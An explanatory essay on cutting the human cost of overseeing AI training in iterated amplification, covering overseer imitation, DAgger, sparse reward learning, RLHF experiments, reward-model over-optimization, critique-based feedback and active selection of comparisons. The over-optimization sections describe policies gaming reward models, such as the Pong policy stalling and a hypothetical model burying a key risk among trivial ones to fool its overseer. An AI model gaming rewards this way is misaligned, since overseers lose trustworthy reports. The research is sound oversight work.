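In the transit example, one human transcript contains four decisions for H' to predict. H' should produce the subquestion about usefulness from the top question alone, then the subquestion about costs from the first subquestion and its answer, and so on up to the final answer. The answers from copies of X are only inputs. Like the human, H' never receives the whole design document.

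X learns from the human only through H', so if H' leaves out a question that the human would have asked, X's answers will probably ignore it too.

With H' in place, N in the formula for human decisions covers only the questions that people still work through. If people handled 2,000 of the 100,000 questions in each round of the example run, the total would fall from 5 million decisions to 100,000, or about 3,300 hours. (The 2,000 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured how many human transcripts H' would need on a realistic task.)

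Human decisions go out of date as X's answers change, so H' has to keep training on new transcripts throughout the run. An H' trained only on early ones, when most subanswers were useless, would have had little practice weighing two sensible cost estimates that disagree. Christiano and colleagues also had H' use a running average of X's recent versions instead of the newest one, because early experiments suggested this made training more stable.

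### The 2018 experiments

In each of the five toy problems that Christiano and colleagues used, X received a large set of facts, such as the connections in a network, and had to answer questions about them. The hand-coded program that stood in for the human could ask X subquestions, or request a single basic fact and immediately receive the correct answer.

One task is to find where an item ends up after k repetitions of a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items. For 13 shuffles, the program asks where the item goes after six, asks where an item in that position goes after six more, and looks up where the last shuffle moves it. H' only has to learn to halve the number of shuffles, ask twice, and look up one more shuffle if the number is odd, while X has to learn to give the final position directly.

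| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Queries to the decomposition oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x go after k shuffles? | Ask about half the shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of x? | Look up the definition of x, then ask for the value of each variable in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | What is the label on the part of the network containing x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled point, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
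| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

The decomposition oracle is the hand-coded program. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained X directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. They point out that having an expert provide that many answers would be prohibitively expensive.

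The saving is in what the overseer has to supply, since X needed slightly more training steps with amplification than without. Christiano and colleagues don't report how many decisions H' made, but their settings give a rough minimum. A training run had at least 100,000 batches, each with 50 sets of facts and at least eight questions per set, so X trained on a question at least 40 million times. It saw each answer about ten times, so H' must have helped produce about 4 million answers. At three or more decisions per answer, H' made at least 12 million decisions, or about 500 for every query to the program.

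The comparison with tens of millions of examples mixes two units. An example is a whole question with its correct answer, while a query is probably a single decision, since each answer took between three and ten calls. If so, the 24,000 queries for shortest path cover between 2,400 and 8,000 questions, which is still far fewer than tens of millions.

The two tasks with the most complicated splitting rules, union find and shortest path, also needed the most queries. For shortest path, the program had to compare two candidates for the first step and keep the one that seemed closer to the destination. Even this rule takes only about a dozen lines to write. Realistic tasks will probably need many more queries, as Christiano and colleagues warn, but a developer today could start from a model that already knows a lot about how people ask questions. So we can't estimate how many queries a real task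 needs just by scaling up the 2018 counts.

### Is splitting a question easier to learn than answering it?

Christiano and colleagues call splitting a question with X's help "strictly easier" than solving it without X. The task is easier to do, since a person who can solve the question alone can ignore the subanswers and write down the solution. But it may not be easier to imitate. If a person could ask any of ten sensible subquestions and picks one out of habit, H' may need many examples to predict the choice, even if the choice hardly matters. In the transit case, H' also has to learn how much money the human thinks a faster commute is worth, and better forecasts from X don't make that easier.

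*Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of learning directly. One language model split each question into at most three subquestions, and another answered them and then the original question. The researchers trained a small model, Vicuna-13B, to imitate GPT-3.5 in one role or the other. The table shows scores out of 100 on three sets of questions: GSM8K (mathematics), DROP (reading) and Bamboogle (questions made by combining two simpler ones).

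| Model that splits | Model that answers | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna, no extra training | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna, trained to split | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, no extra training | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained to answer | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

After training, Vicuna could replace GPT-3.5 at splitting questions with almost no loss, but it was still much worse at answering them. This supports the argument, though the second row shows that Vicuna could already split questions fairly well before this training, so it had less to learn. Wu, Bai and colleagues suspect that the ability to split questions is easy to copy from a stronger model but hard to acquire in the first place.

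The experiment also leaves out much of what H' has to do. The splitting model wrote all its subquestions before seeing any answers, whereas H' has to react to each answer as it arrives. H' also has to give the final answer, which the other model gave in this experiment.

One objection from online discussion of iterated amplification is that learning all the subtasks may be much harder for X than learning the original task. Suppose the task is to predict some property of a molecule. A model trained on enough measurements might find a shortcut that predicts the property well. But an overseer who knows quantum mechanics would split the question into the steps of a physical simulation, which may be much harder for X to learn than the shortcut. If the overseer doesn't know quantum mechanics, the subtasks would include discovering it. X could then fail even if H' were easy to train.

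One reply is that the aim is to find any structure that lets X make the prediction, so the overseer doesn't have to simulate the molecule. The full tree of subquestions can be enormous because nobody ever runs it. Some of that structure may be an opaque rule that works, in which case the developers need a separate argument that it is safe. The critic suggested training a separate model on the measurements and letting the overseer consult it in the next round. A defender of the method agreed that it might end up that way, but said the amplified overseer would probably still have to reproduce or check most of the work that such a model does implicitly.

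Translation raises a similar problem. A model can learn translation from pairs of sentences. An overseer who works phrase by phrase needs explicit knowledge of grammar and meaning, which may be harder for a model to learn. The defence accepted this as a general restriction on iterated amplification.

The molecule example seems less damaging for the tasks that motivate the method. A developer who has plenty of measurements can train on them directly. In the transit case the developer doesn't have them, and the alternative is to imitate people's guesses. But X still has to be able to learn to answer the subquestions, or it will keep giving poor subanswers.

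### Mistakes in transcripts the human never saw

Updating H' continuously deals with changes in X but not with the effects of mistakes made by H'. In the first process of the loop, the human makes every decision, so H' only learns to continue transcripts that a human began. In the third process, H' has to continue transcripts that it began. Suppose H' generates a question about which transit design costs less to build, where the human would have asked about total cost. The next question should be about maintenance, but the human transcripts may contain no example of this because the human never asked the narrower question.

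Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake in 1% of familiar situations and gets every decision wrong after its first mistake. Over five decisions it makes 0.15 mistakes on average, compared with 0.05 if it always recovers. Over 50 decisions it makes about 11, compared with 0.5. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* that, in the worst case, the error of plain imitation can grow with the square of the number of decisions.

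Most transcripts are short, so mistakes have little chance to compound within one. But a wrong final answer becomes a training target for X, and X's answers appear in later transcripts, so errors could also build up from round to round.

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), a method from 2011, deals with this by training the imitator on situations it gets into itself. In round i, the expert acts at each step with probability βᵢ and the learner acts otherwise:

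policy used in round i = βᵢ × expert + (1 − βᵢ) × learner

The expert also records what they would have done at every step, including steps where the learner acted. The learner then trains on everything recorded so far, and βᵢ falls towards zero over the rounds. With DAgger, the error grows only in proportion to the number of decisions.

To apply this to H', developers would let it make some of the decisions in a transcript, but still ask the human what they would decide at all five steps. Each transcript would need as many human decisions as before, but some would show how to recover from a mistake. Hubinger suggests something similar, with the model replacing the human part of the time, and considers the result effectively the same procedure. That is true only while the model makes the decisions the human would. If nobody labels the model's steps, its mistakes stay uncorrected in the transcripts.

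Li and colleagues tested DAgger on language models that fix bugs in real software, with a larger model as the expert. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 22.9% of the tasks after plain imitation and 27.3% after DAgger, while an 8-billion-parameter model solved 23.4% and 29.8%. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the gains were two and seven tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

They also measured how far the smaller model's choices differed from the expert's in situations the smaller model had reached by itself. With plain imitation, the gap narrowed at first and then widened as training continued, but with DAgger it stayed narrow. Letting the smaller model act alone from the start worked less well early on, because a weak model soon got stuck. This suggests that the human should make most decisions at first and hand over to H' gradually.

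The expert in this experiment was a model, so its labels took no human time. DAgger needs continuous input from the expert (*ASkDAgger*, 2025). Letting the learner begin and having the expert take over partway through, as in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), would require fewer labels. If H' made the first two decisions in a transcript, the human would make three instead of five, though they would still have to read the first two. Li and colleagues tried a version of this, which solved 24.5% and 27.3% of the tasks with the two models. Their expert still labelled every step, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with fewer labels.

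Robotics researchers have also reduced how much help a learner needs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which the robot asks for help only in unfamiliar or risky situations, and others in which a person takes over when the robot struggles. It concludes that corrections help only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter. This could be a problem for H', because a narrow subquestion can look reasonable, and a human who lets it pass teaches H' to ask it again.

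### How much human data recent systems used

Language models can now split many questions without training for it. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) instructed GPT-5 to work through very long texts by writing code that divides the text and passes pieces to other copies of a model. One test required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text directly, 43.9 when it could use code but not call other copies, and 58.0 when it could do both. With three levels of calls, it scored 76.0. On questions about software repositories, though, three levels of calls did no better than no calls.

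Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on 1,000 records of a larger model working this way, and its scores rose by a median of 28%. They trained it only to divide the work and make the calls, because they reasoned that answering a single piece takes roughly the same skills as general reasoning. H' and X divide the work in much the same way, so this is some evidence that H' can learn its part from relatively few examples.

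*POQD* (2025) lists many earlier systems that learned from subquestions written by people, but notes that most datasets don't contain human-written subquestions. For *Panini* (2026), GPT-5 wrote the subquestions and people reviewed all of them, removing any that were wrong, redundant or too finely split. The final training set had 1,780 examples.

Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DecomposeRL*, trained a model to check factual claims by asking itself questions about a document. They used 5,464 claims from existing datasets, each labelled as supported or refuted, and no subquestions written by people. The model earned a higher reward for a question if removing its answer turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the researchers instead asked a language model to rate each question's relevance, it gave nearly all of them about 0.9 out of 1, including some that led to the wrong verdict.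 Their method also beat the systems they compared it with when only 10% of the claims, about 550, had labels.

| System | What it learned from | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 | Instructions only | The instructions |
| Zhang and colleagues, small model | 1,000 records from a larger model | No subquestions |
| *Panini* | 1,780 sets of subquestions from GPT-5 | A review of every set |
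| Roy Dipta and colleagues | 5,464 labelled claims | Existing verdicts, no subquestions |

These numbers are far below the millions of decisions in the example run, and they suggest that H' could learn to split questions competently from a few thousand examples or fewer. But most of these systems had correct answers to train or test against, while iterated amplification is meant for questions without such a measure of quality. Christiano and colleagues say that where one exists, an AI could search for whatever method worked best.

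The most useful way to split a question may also differ from the way a person would split it. In *One More Question is Enough* (2025), a model answered financial and other specialist questions better with subquestions from another, trained model than with subquestions written by people. The paper suggests that people can't always tell which steps a model needs. A developer who trains H' for accuracy might therefore get better subquestions but lose some of what the human's choices convey about the objective.

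*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that relying on people to split tasks is hard to scale to complex ones, and proposes training a strong AI to divide them into parts that a human-level AI can judge. Similarly, *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) used people's experience of repairing faulty programs to train a model to divide programs into parts that were easier to repair. The model made little difference on problems that took people less than 25 minutes, but helped them work faster and better on those that took more than 40.

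If a model can already propose sensible subquestions, people could use more of their decisions to correct its proposals and give final answers. In the transit case, a person might accept each of the model's three subquestions in a few seconds, then spend most of their time deciding how much a faster commute is worth. Researchers didn't measure, for any of the recent systems, how many examples a model needs to learn a judgment like that.

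## Learning from sparse human evaluations

H' saves human time by imitating the overseer's steps. Developers can instead ask the overseer to score a small sample of the model's finished answers, and train a reward model to score the rest. In iterated amplification the overseer is the amplified human, so each score may require a whole transcript. In the transit case, X would recommend one of the two designs and explain why. A person would ask copies of X whether the cost estimates are sound and whether the answer overlooks any riders, then score the answer. The reward model has to predict that score from the question and answer alone.

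### Rewards on a few episodes

Paul Christiano calls learning from sparse evaluations semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The model receives a reward for only a small fraction of its episodes, or attempts at a task, but developers still want it to do well on all of them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for every episode.

Christiano argues for learning from sparse human evaluations because a good reward is too complicated for anyone to write as a fast program. It must include predictions of an action's long-term effects and judgments about how good those effects are. A person can still judge one action at a time, which is easier than writing the program. Christiano would use simple measures, such as passengers carried per dollar, only as hints early in training and keep the slow human judgment as the goal.

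Like the human decisions in transcripts, these judgments go out of date as the model changes. Developers have to keep collecting them, so the cost of each one matters a lot.

Christiano also gives a rule for how sparse the judgments need to be. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the policy (the model in training), developers should consult it less than a tenth as often as they run the policy. To see why, let the policy cost 1 per episode, let the overseer cost c, and let f be the fraction of episodes that the overseer scores:

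cost per episode = 1 + f × c

With c = 10 and f = 1/10, the overseer costs as much as the policy, which doubles the total cost. If f is smaller, the overseer costs less than the policy.

With a human overseer, c is much larger. Suppose an answer costs one cent of computation, and a person who earns $30 an hour takes 10 minutes to score it. The score then costs $5, so c is 500 and the developers can afford to score fewer than one answer in 500. If X gave one answer to each of the 1 million questions in the example run, people would score fewer than 2,000 of them. (The prices are invented.)

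The rule is based on how many answers developers have the resources to score, and the model may need more. If it needed one answer in 50 scored, each episode would take 11 times the resources of running the policy alone. Christiano thinks even a tenfold slowdown could be a small disadvantage compared with giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well reinforcement learning works.

Critics have argued in online discussion that a few evaluations may not contain enough information to identify the true reward, however good the learning algorithm is. They have also argued that a developer with an amplified overseer might not need rewards, because the overseer can demonstrate good answers for the model to copy. Christiano doubts that a system trained only by copying could compete with one trained by reinforcement learning, unless reinforcement learning adds nothing.

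Random samples also tend to miss rare mistakes with serious consequences. If a dangerous type of question comes up once in 100,000, a sample of 2,000 answers has a 98% chance of missing it. Christiano suggests giving the model more of these questions in training and scaling their rewards down to compensate, but he says nobody really knows how to handle the rarest cases.

### The 2017 experiments

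The idea worked early on in games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained models that needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could score. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the model's recent behaviour. People chose the better clip, called the two equal, or said they couldn't compare them.

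A reward model learned to give each moment of a clip a reward. If r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards of the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A clip whose total is 1 higher should therefore win 73% of the time. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers this to 71%. The policy trained on the predicted rewards while people kept comparing new clips and the reward model kept learning from their comparisons.

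| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Matched or beat training on the true reward in some games |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned to move forward on one leg |
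| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Kept level much of the time, but changes of background confused it |

People judged less than 1% of what the policies did. In the driving game Enduro, the learning algorithm did better with human comparisons than with the game's own score. It struggled to discover how to pass other cars by trial and error, and people gave credit for any progress towards passing one. In Qbert, the policy never learned to finish the first level from human comparisons, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with real people comes from a single run.

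Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, so each experiment with real people needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. If each judgment required reading a transcript for 10 minutes, 5,500 judgments would take more than 900 hours.

The experiments also suggest how much work people should judge at a time. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. Cutting clips below one or two seconds saved little human time, so it was probably wasteful. Very short answers may be similarly inefficient to evaluate, because a person has to understand the question before judging even one sentence.

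In one test, Christiano, Leike and colleagues collected human comparisons of clips only at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips had not trained the reward model to rate this behaviour.

### Over-optimization

The Pong policy is an example of over-optimization, where more training against a reward model lowers the score that the true overseer would give. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They couldn't afford enough human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true overseer and trained smaller reward models on its choices.

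One way to train against a reward model is reinforcement learning. A simpler way to use one is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest predicted score. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the true score R followed these curves:

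best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gain and β how quickly it wears off. Both depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The true score would then fall, returning to its starting level at d = 5. The predicted score would keep rising, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline.

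Some of the gain is lost because the answer with the highest predicted score is probably one the reward model has overrated, so its true score is lower than predicted. Under simple assumptions about the noise in the model's scores, this makes the gain smaller but never makes the true score fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the policy starts to produce answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In the transit case, good answers might at first list more risks than bad ones. The reward model could learn to reward long lists, and X could then learn to hide the risk that matters among forty trivial ones.

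The overseer can also be flawed. Critics of amplification point out that training could find answers that happen to fool the overseer, even if the model never tries to fool anyone. Gao and colleagues didn't capture this problem because their setup treated the larger reward model as correct by definition.

### How much more data helps

More labels reduce over-optimization, but Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, they all improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times made no difference to the true score.

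The price calculation above allows fewer than 2,000 scores for the whole example run, too few by this measure to train a useful reward model. But the threshold comes from models trained in 2022 that had to learn grading from the labels. A developer can now start with a language model that grades reasonably well from instructions alone.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence the developers allow, the gain over the starting model grows roughly in proportion to

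√min(log M, K)

A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and gives no information about the quality of any others, so at best the policy can learn to pick the best of those 2M. If quality follows a bell curve and M is large, that answer is better than average by about √(2 ln(2M)) standard deviations. K sets a second limit, because a policy that stays close to the starting model can't concentrate on the few best answers.

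Collecting 10,000 comparisons instead of 1 million therefore lowers the attainable gain by only about 18%. This is encouraging for sparse evaluation, but only if the developer also optimizes less. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with log M, which would make K about 9 for 10,000 comparisons and 14 for 1 million, ignoring how well comparisons carry over between prompts.

In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons from a reward model with 70 billion parameters, the formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the results. The tests used only comparisons collected in advance from the starting model's answers, so the formula doesn't show what developers could gain by collecting labels during training.

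Developers can also make a reward model more robust without new labels. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), combining several reward models gave better true scores than using one, and this gain added to the gain from more data.

### Fresh labels

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit of collecting new labels as the policy changes. If developers cover the same total distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model before each stage, the final true score should rise by

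β × d × log k

Four stages would add about 1.4βd and ten stages about 2.3βd, so each extra stage helps less. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same throughout.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such stages with small language models, again using a larger reward model in place of people. In each stage they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions. Over-optimization shrank from one stage to the next but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after three stages.

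Training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far worked much better than the alternatives, perhaps partly because the pooled dataset was larger. Policies that had over-optimized often failed to recover in later stages. Restarting from the original model each time was safer but limited how far the policy could improve.

Pooling may work less well in iterated amplification. Wolf and colleagues used an overseer whose standard never changed, but an amplified human may approve an answer with help from a weaker X, then reject it in a later round when X is stronger. Developers might then have to discard some old scores or pay for new ones.

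### Written feedback in place of scores

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied whether written critiques could reduce the number of evaluations needed. They focused on tasks where experts can judge outputs well but can't judge enough of them.

Ye and Benton used two tasks, each with a stronger AI model as the expert. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 evaluated them. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each, and Claude Opus 4.5 evaluated the plans. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output, then scored the output out of 100. The reward model, which they call the proxy, was based on the same model as the policy, so Qwen3-8B learned from a grader about as capable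 as itself.

They also trained each policy with the expert scoring every output, which took on the order of 100,000 evaluations. This raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. They measured cheaper methods by the performance gap recovered, the share of that improvement each method achieved:

performance gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (score with full expert supervision − starting score)

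For comparison, they gave the proxy the expert's grading instructions, trained against it with no further feedback, and stopped when the expert's score began to fall. This recovered 8% of the gap for Qwen and 39% for Haiku.

Their own method repeats a cycle:

1. Train the policy against the proxy until over-optimization begins.
2. Stop and collect the expert's critiques of the policy's latest outputs.
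3. Use the critiques to update the proxy, then continue training.

The researchers tried two ways of updating the proxy. With prompting, the expert model turned a few critiques into a rubric, a set of grading criteria with instructions for assigning points. With fine-tuning, the proxy trained on thousands of critiques and learned to write similar ones before giving a score. Fine-tuned proxies were more robust, so they were updated at fixed intervals instead of after over-optimization appeared.

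| Policy | Method | Share of the gap recovered | Reduction in expert evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Prompting | Up to 35% | About 50 times |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning, fewer critiques | About 80% | Up to 20 times |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning, more critiques | 100% | 3 times |
| Haiku 4.5 | Prompting | About 35% | About 30 times |
| Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times |

The prompting result for Haiku is disappointing because rubrics added nothing to the 39% that the untouched proxy had already recovered. Haiku could grade research plans fairly well from the instructions alone. Rubrics clearly improved on Qwen's 8%, but nearly all of the gain came from the first update. Showing the proxy a few complete examples of the expert's grading was mostly less effective than a rubric. The exception was giving Qwen's proxy separate examples for each story prompt, which matched the rubrics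 by recovering about 35% but took around 5,000 evaluations instead of 3,000.

Fine-tuning needed a large first batch of critiques, because training Qwen's proxy on a small batch made it agree less with the expert than before. The run that recovered about 80% of the gap with the fewest critiques started with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. The run that recovered all of it started with 20,000 and added 10,000.

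### What the evaluations paid for

The prompting runs used most of their evaluations to detect over-optimization and choose between proxies. For Qwen, each rubric drew on only 10 critiques. The researchers then compared 20 candidate rubrics by how well each agreed with the expert on 800 stories, though they could reuse existing evaluations. They also collected 100 new evaluations every 50 training steps to check whether the true score had fallen. At that rate, 1,000 steps require 2,000 evaluations for the checks alone.

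The checks were necessary because Ye and Benton found it hard to reverse over-optimization once it had happened. They tried to predict changes in the expert's score from how well the proxy agreed with the expert, but this overestimated the improvement and often predicted a rise while the score was falling. Measuring the agreement cleanly also took around 1,000 evaluations, so replacing the checks with this method would require many evaluations even if it worked.

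A proxy's agreement with the expert on early outputs can be particularly misleading. In a separate test, Ye and Benton restarted Qwen from its original state and trained it against proxies from different stages of the fine-tuning runs. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from the original model. But Qwen recovered the whole gap with the proxies from the second and third stages, but not with the one from the first, which had trained only on stories from the original model. The later proxies had also seen more critiques in total, so the result doesn't separate the effect of fresh critiques from the effect of more critiques.

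### Why scores alone failed sooner

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy for Qwen on the expert's scores without the critiques, using as many evaluations as their largest fine-tuning run. The policy over-optimized within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but the agreement collapsed again as the policy changed.

A likely explanation is that many rules can fit the same scores. Suppose the expert gives one story 40 because its ending contradicts its opening, and another 70 because it holds together. If the second story is also longer, a proxy trained only on the scores might learn to reward length. That rule would fit the training stories but fail once the policy began writing longer incoherent ones. A critique that identifies the contradiction makes this mistake less likely.

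Some of the extra robustness may come from reasoning rather than from the critiques, though, because the proxy trained on critiques wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other produced a number directly. In a related test, proxies that learned from critiques with the scores removed did as well as those that learned from both, which is better evidence that the critiques are valuable. People who struggle to score consistently might therefore be able to write only critiques.

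Critiques take people longer than scores, so human time falls by less than the number of evaluations does. At the reading speed of the labellers in the book study, a 1,000-word story takes about 5.5 minutes to read. If a score then takes half a minute and a critique takes 10 minutes longer than a score, the total time per story is about 6 minutes for a score and 16 minutes for a critique. The reported reductions for Qwen imply that full supervision took about 150,000 evaluations.

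| Training for Qwen3-8B | Evaluations | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervision, scores only | 150,000 | 6 | 15,000 |
| Critiques, all of the gap recovered | 50,000 | 16 | 13,300 |
| Critiques, about 80% recovered | 7,500 | 16 | 2,000 |

On these assumptions, the threefold reduction saves hardly any human time, while the twentyfold reduction still saves a lot. An expert scoring a research plan might have to think for so long before giving any score that writing down the reasons would add relatively little time.

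### How far the result carries over

Ye and Benton tested only two tasks and ran each method with one or two random seeds, even though runs with identical data sometimes differed considerably. The differences between fine-tuning and prompting are probably too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 35% and 39% for Haiku is less than one point on the expert's scale and could easily be due to chance.

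The simulated expert is a bigger limitation. Opus 4.1 followed the same instructions every time, though its scores for the same story varied by four or five points. Human experts get tired, and they disagree with each other about what makes a good story or a good experiment. A proxy might need many more critiques to learn from a group of people than from one model.

In both tasks the expert was also much more capable than the policy. An amplified human may be only modestly better than X, so its critiques could miss many of the faults a stronger expert would find. Nobody has tested whether a few thousand critiques from such an overseer are enough to keep a proxy reliable.

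## Choosing which questions to put to the human

People can judge only a small share of a model's answers, so it matters which ones they see. If developers pick cases at random, many labels go to cases that the reward model already predicts correctly. Active query selection means choosing the cases whose labels should improve the reward model most.

### Selection rules on four cases

Suppose X has written pairs of answers to transit questions, and developers can afford to have a person compare only two of the pairs. They have trained four reward models on the same earlier labels from different random starting points. Such a group is an ensemble. For each pair, each model predicts the probability that the person will prefer the first answer. (The numbers are invented.)

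| Pair | What the answers differ on | Four predictions | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The colour of the trains | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
| B | Whether faster trips justify higher fares | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| C | The same trade-off with slightly different fares | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| D | Whether to serve a remote district | 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.28 bits |

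The average prediction is 0.5 for every pair, so a rule that uses only the average can't distinguish between them. But all four models predict 0.5 for pair A, so a label on it would not show which model is right. A rule based on disagreement picks the pair whose predictions have the highest variance, which is B or C.

Expected information gain measures how much a label should reduce the uncertainty about which model is right:

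information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For pair B, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53.

Developers should choose B and D, even though B and C have the two highest scores, because B and C are almost the same question. If the person prefers the first answer in B, the first two models become nine times as credible as the other two. A label on C would then add only 0.21 bits, while a label on D would add 0.28. The same holds if the person prefers the second answer. Many selection methods also reward diversity to avoid this overlap.

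### Uncertainty that a label can't usefully reduce

An ensemble of reward models can disagree about questions that aren't worth putting to a human. The models may disagree about a garbled question because none of them was trained on anything like it, but a label on it would teach them little about the questions that matter. And if two answers are long and confusing, the person may choose between them almost at random, but the reward models would still be trained on that choice as if it were a real preference.

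Some uncertainty also makes no difference to the decision. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, consider the margin between two answers, which is the first answer's reward minus the second's. Suppose the estimated margin is 3 and could be off by 2. The first answer is then better anywhere in the plausible range, from 1 to 5. For another pair, the estimate is 0.2 and could be off by 0.5, so either answer could be better even though the range is much narrower. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

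possible error − |estimated margin|

This is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the person sees the second.

Zhao and Jun work out the saving for a simple case with d unrelated kinds of comparison, where the true margin is a small number ε for one kind and 1 for all the others. Always reducing the largest uncertainty takes on the order of d/ε² labels, because many of the labels go to kinds that are already settled. Their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 kinds and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

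They also give a more complicated algorithm and bound the number of labels it needs to get every comparison right with high probability. The bound's main term depends on the largest ratio of uncertainty to margin among the pairs, once the algorithm has spread its labels to make that largest ratio as small as possible. This bound is lower for easier sets of pairs, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. If the true margins are bounded, no method that is reliable on every such problem can improve on the main term by more than a constant factor.

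The guarantee assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, that no two answers tie exactly, and that people choose according to the usual formula. Developers must also know in advance how lopsided the choices can be. The algorithm has to repeat every query from its main phase, because the statistical bound doesn't hold for queries chosen in response to earlier labels. This roughly doubles the human work in that phase.

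Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on recorded human choices from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They kept a small Gemma model fixed and trained only a final layer, adding 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on the questions their rule selected consistently predicted held-out choices better than those trained on questions selected at random or by four other rules. This is useful evidence because the labels came from people, but the researchers did not train a language model against these reward models.

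A drawback of the rule is that it treats every wrong prediction as equally bad. In the example above, about half of the 200 labels would go to the one kind of comparison that is nearly tied, where a wrong choice does the least harm.

### The DeepMind study

The largest reported reduction in human judgments comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and kept 1,000 more for tuning and 1,000 for evaluation. For each training prompt, they collected one choice between two responses, in batches of 64. They compared four methods.

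| Method | Which model writes the responses | When training uses new labels | Which two responses get a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting model | Once, at the end | A random pair |
| Periodic RLHF | The latest model | After every 25,600 labels, restarting each time | A random pair |
| Online RLHF | The latest model | After every 64 labels | A random 2 of 16 |
| Information-directed exploration | The latest model | After every 64 labels | The 2 of 16 with the highest variance |

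The fourth method needs a measure of uncertainty, so its reward model includes an ensemble of 100 members. Each member combines a small network with fixed random weights and a small network trained on the labels. The fixed networks help keep the members' predictions different for responses unlike those already labelled. All the members share one large language model, so the ensemble increases the number of parameters by well under 5%. Sixteen responses give 120 possible pairs, and the method picks the pair for which the members' predictions vary most.

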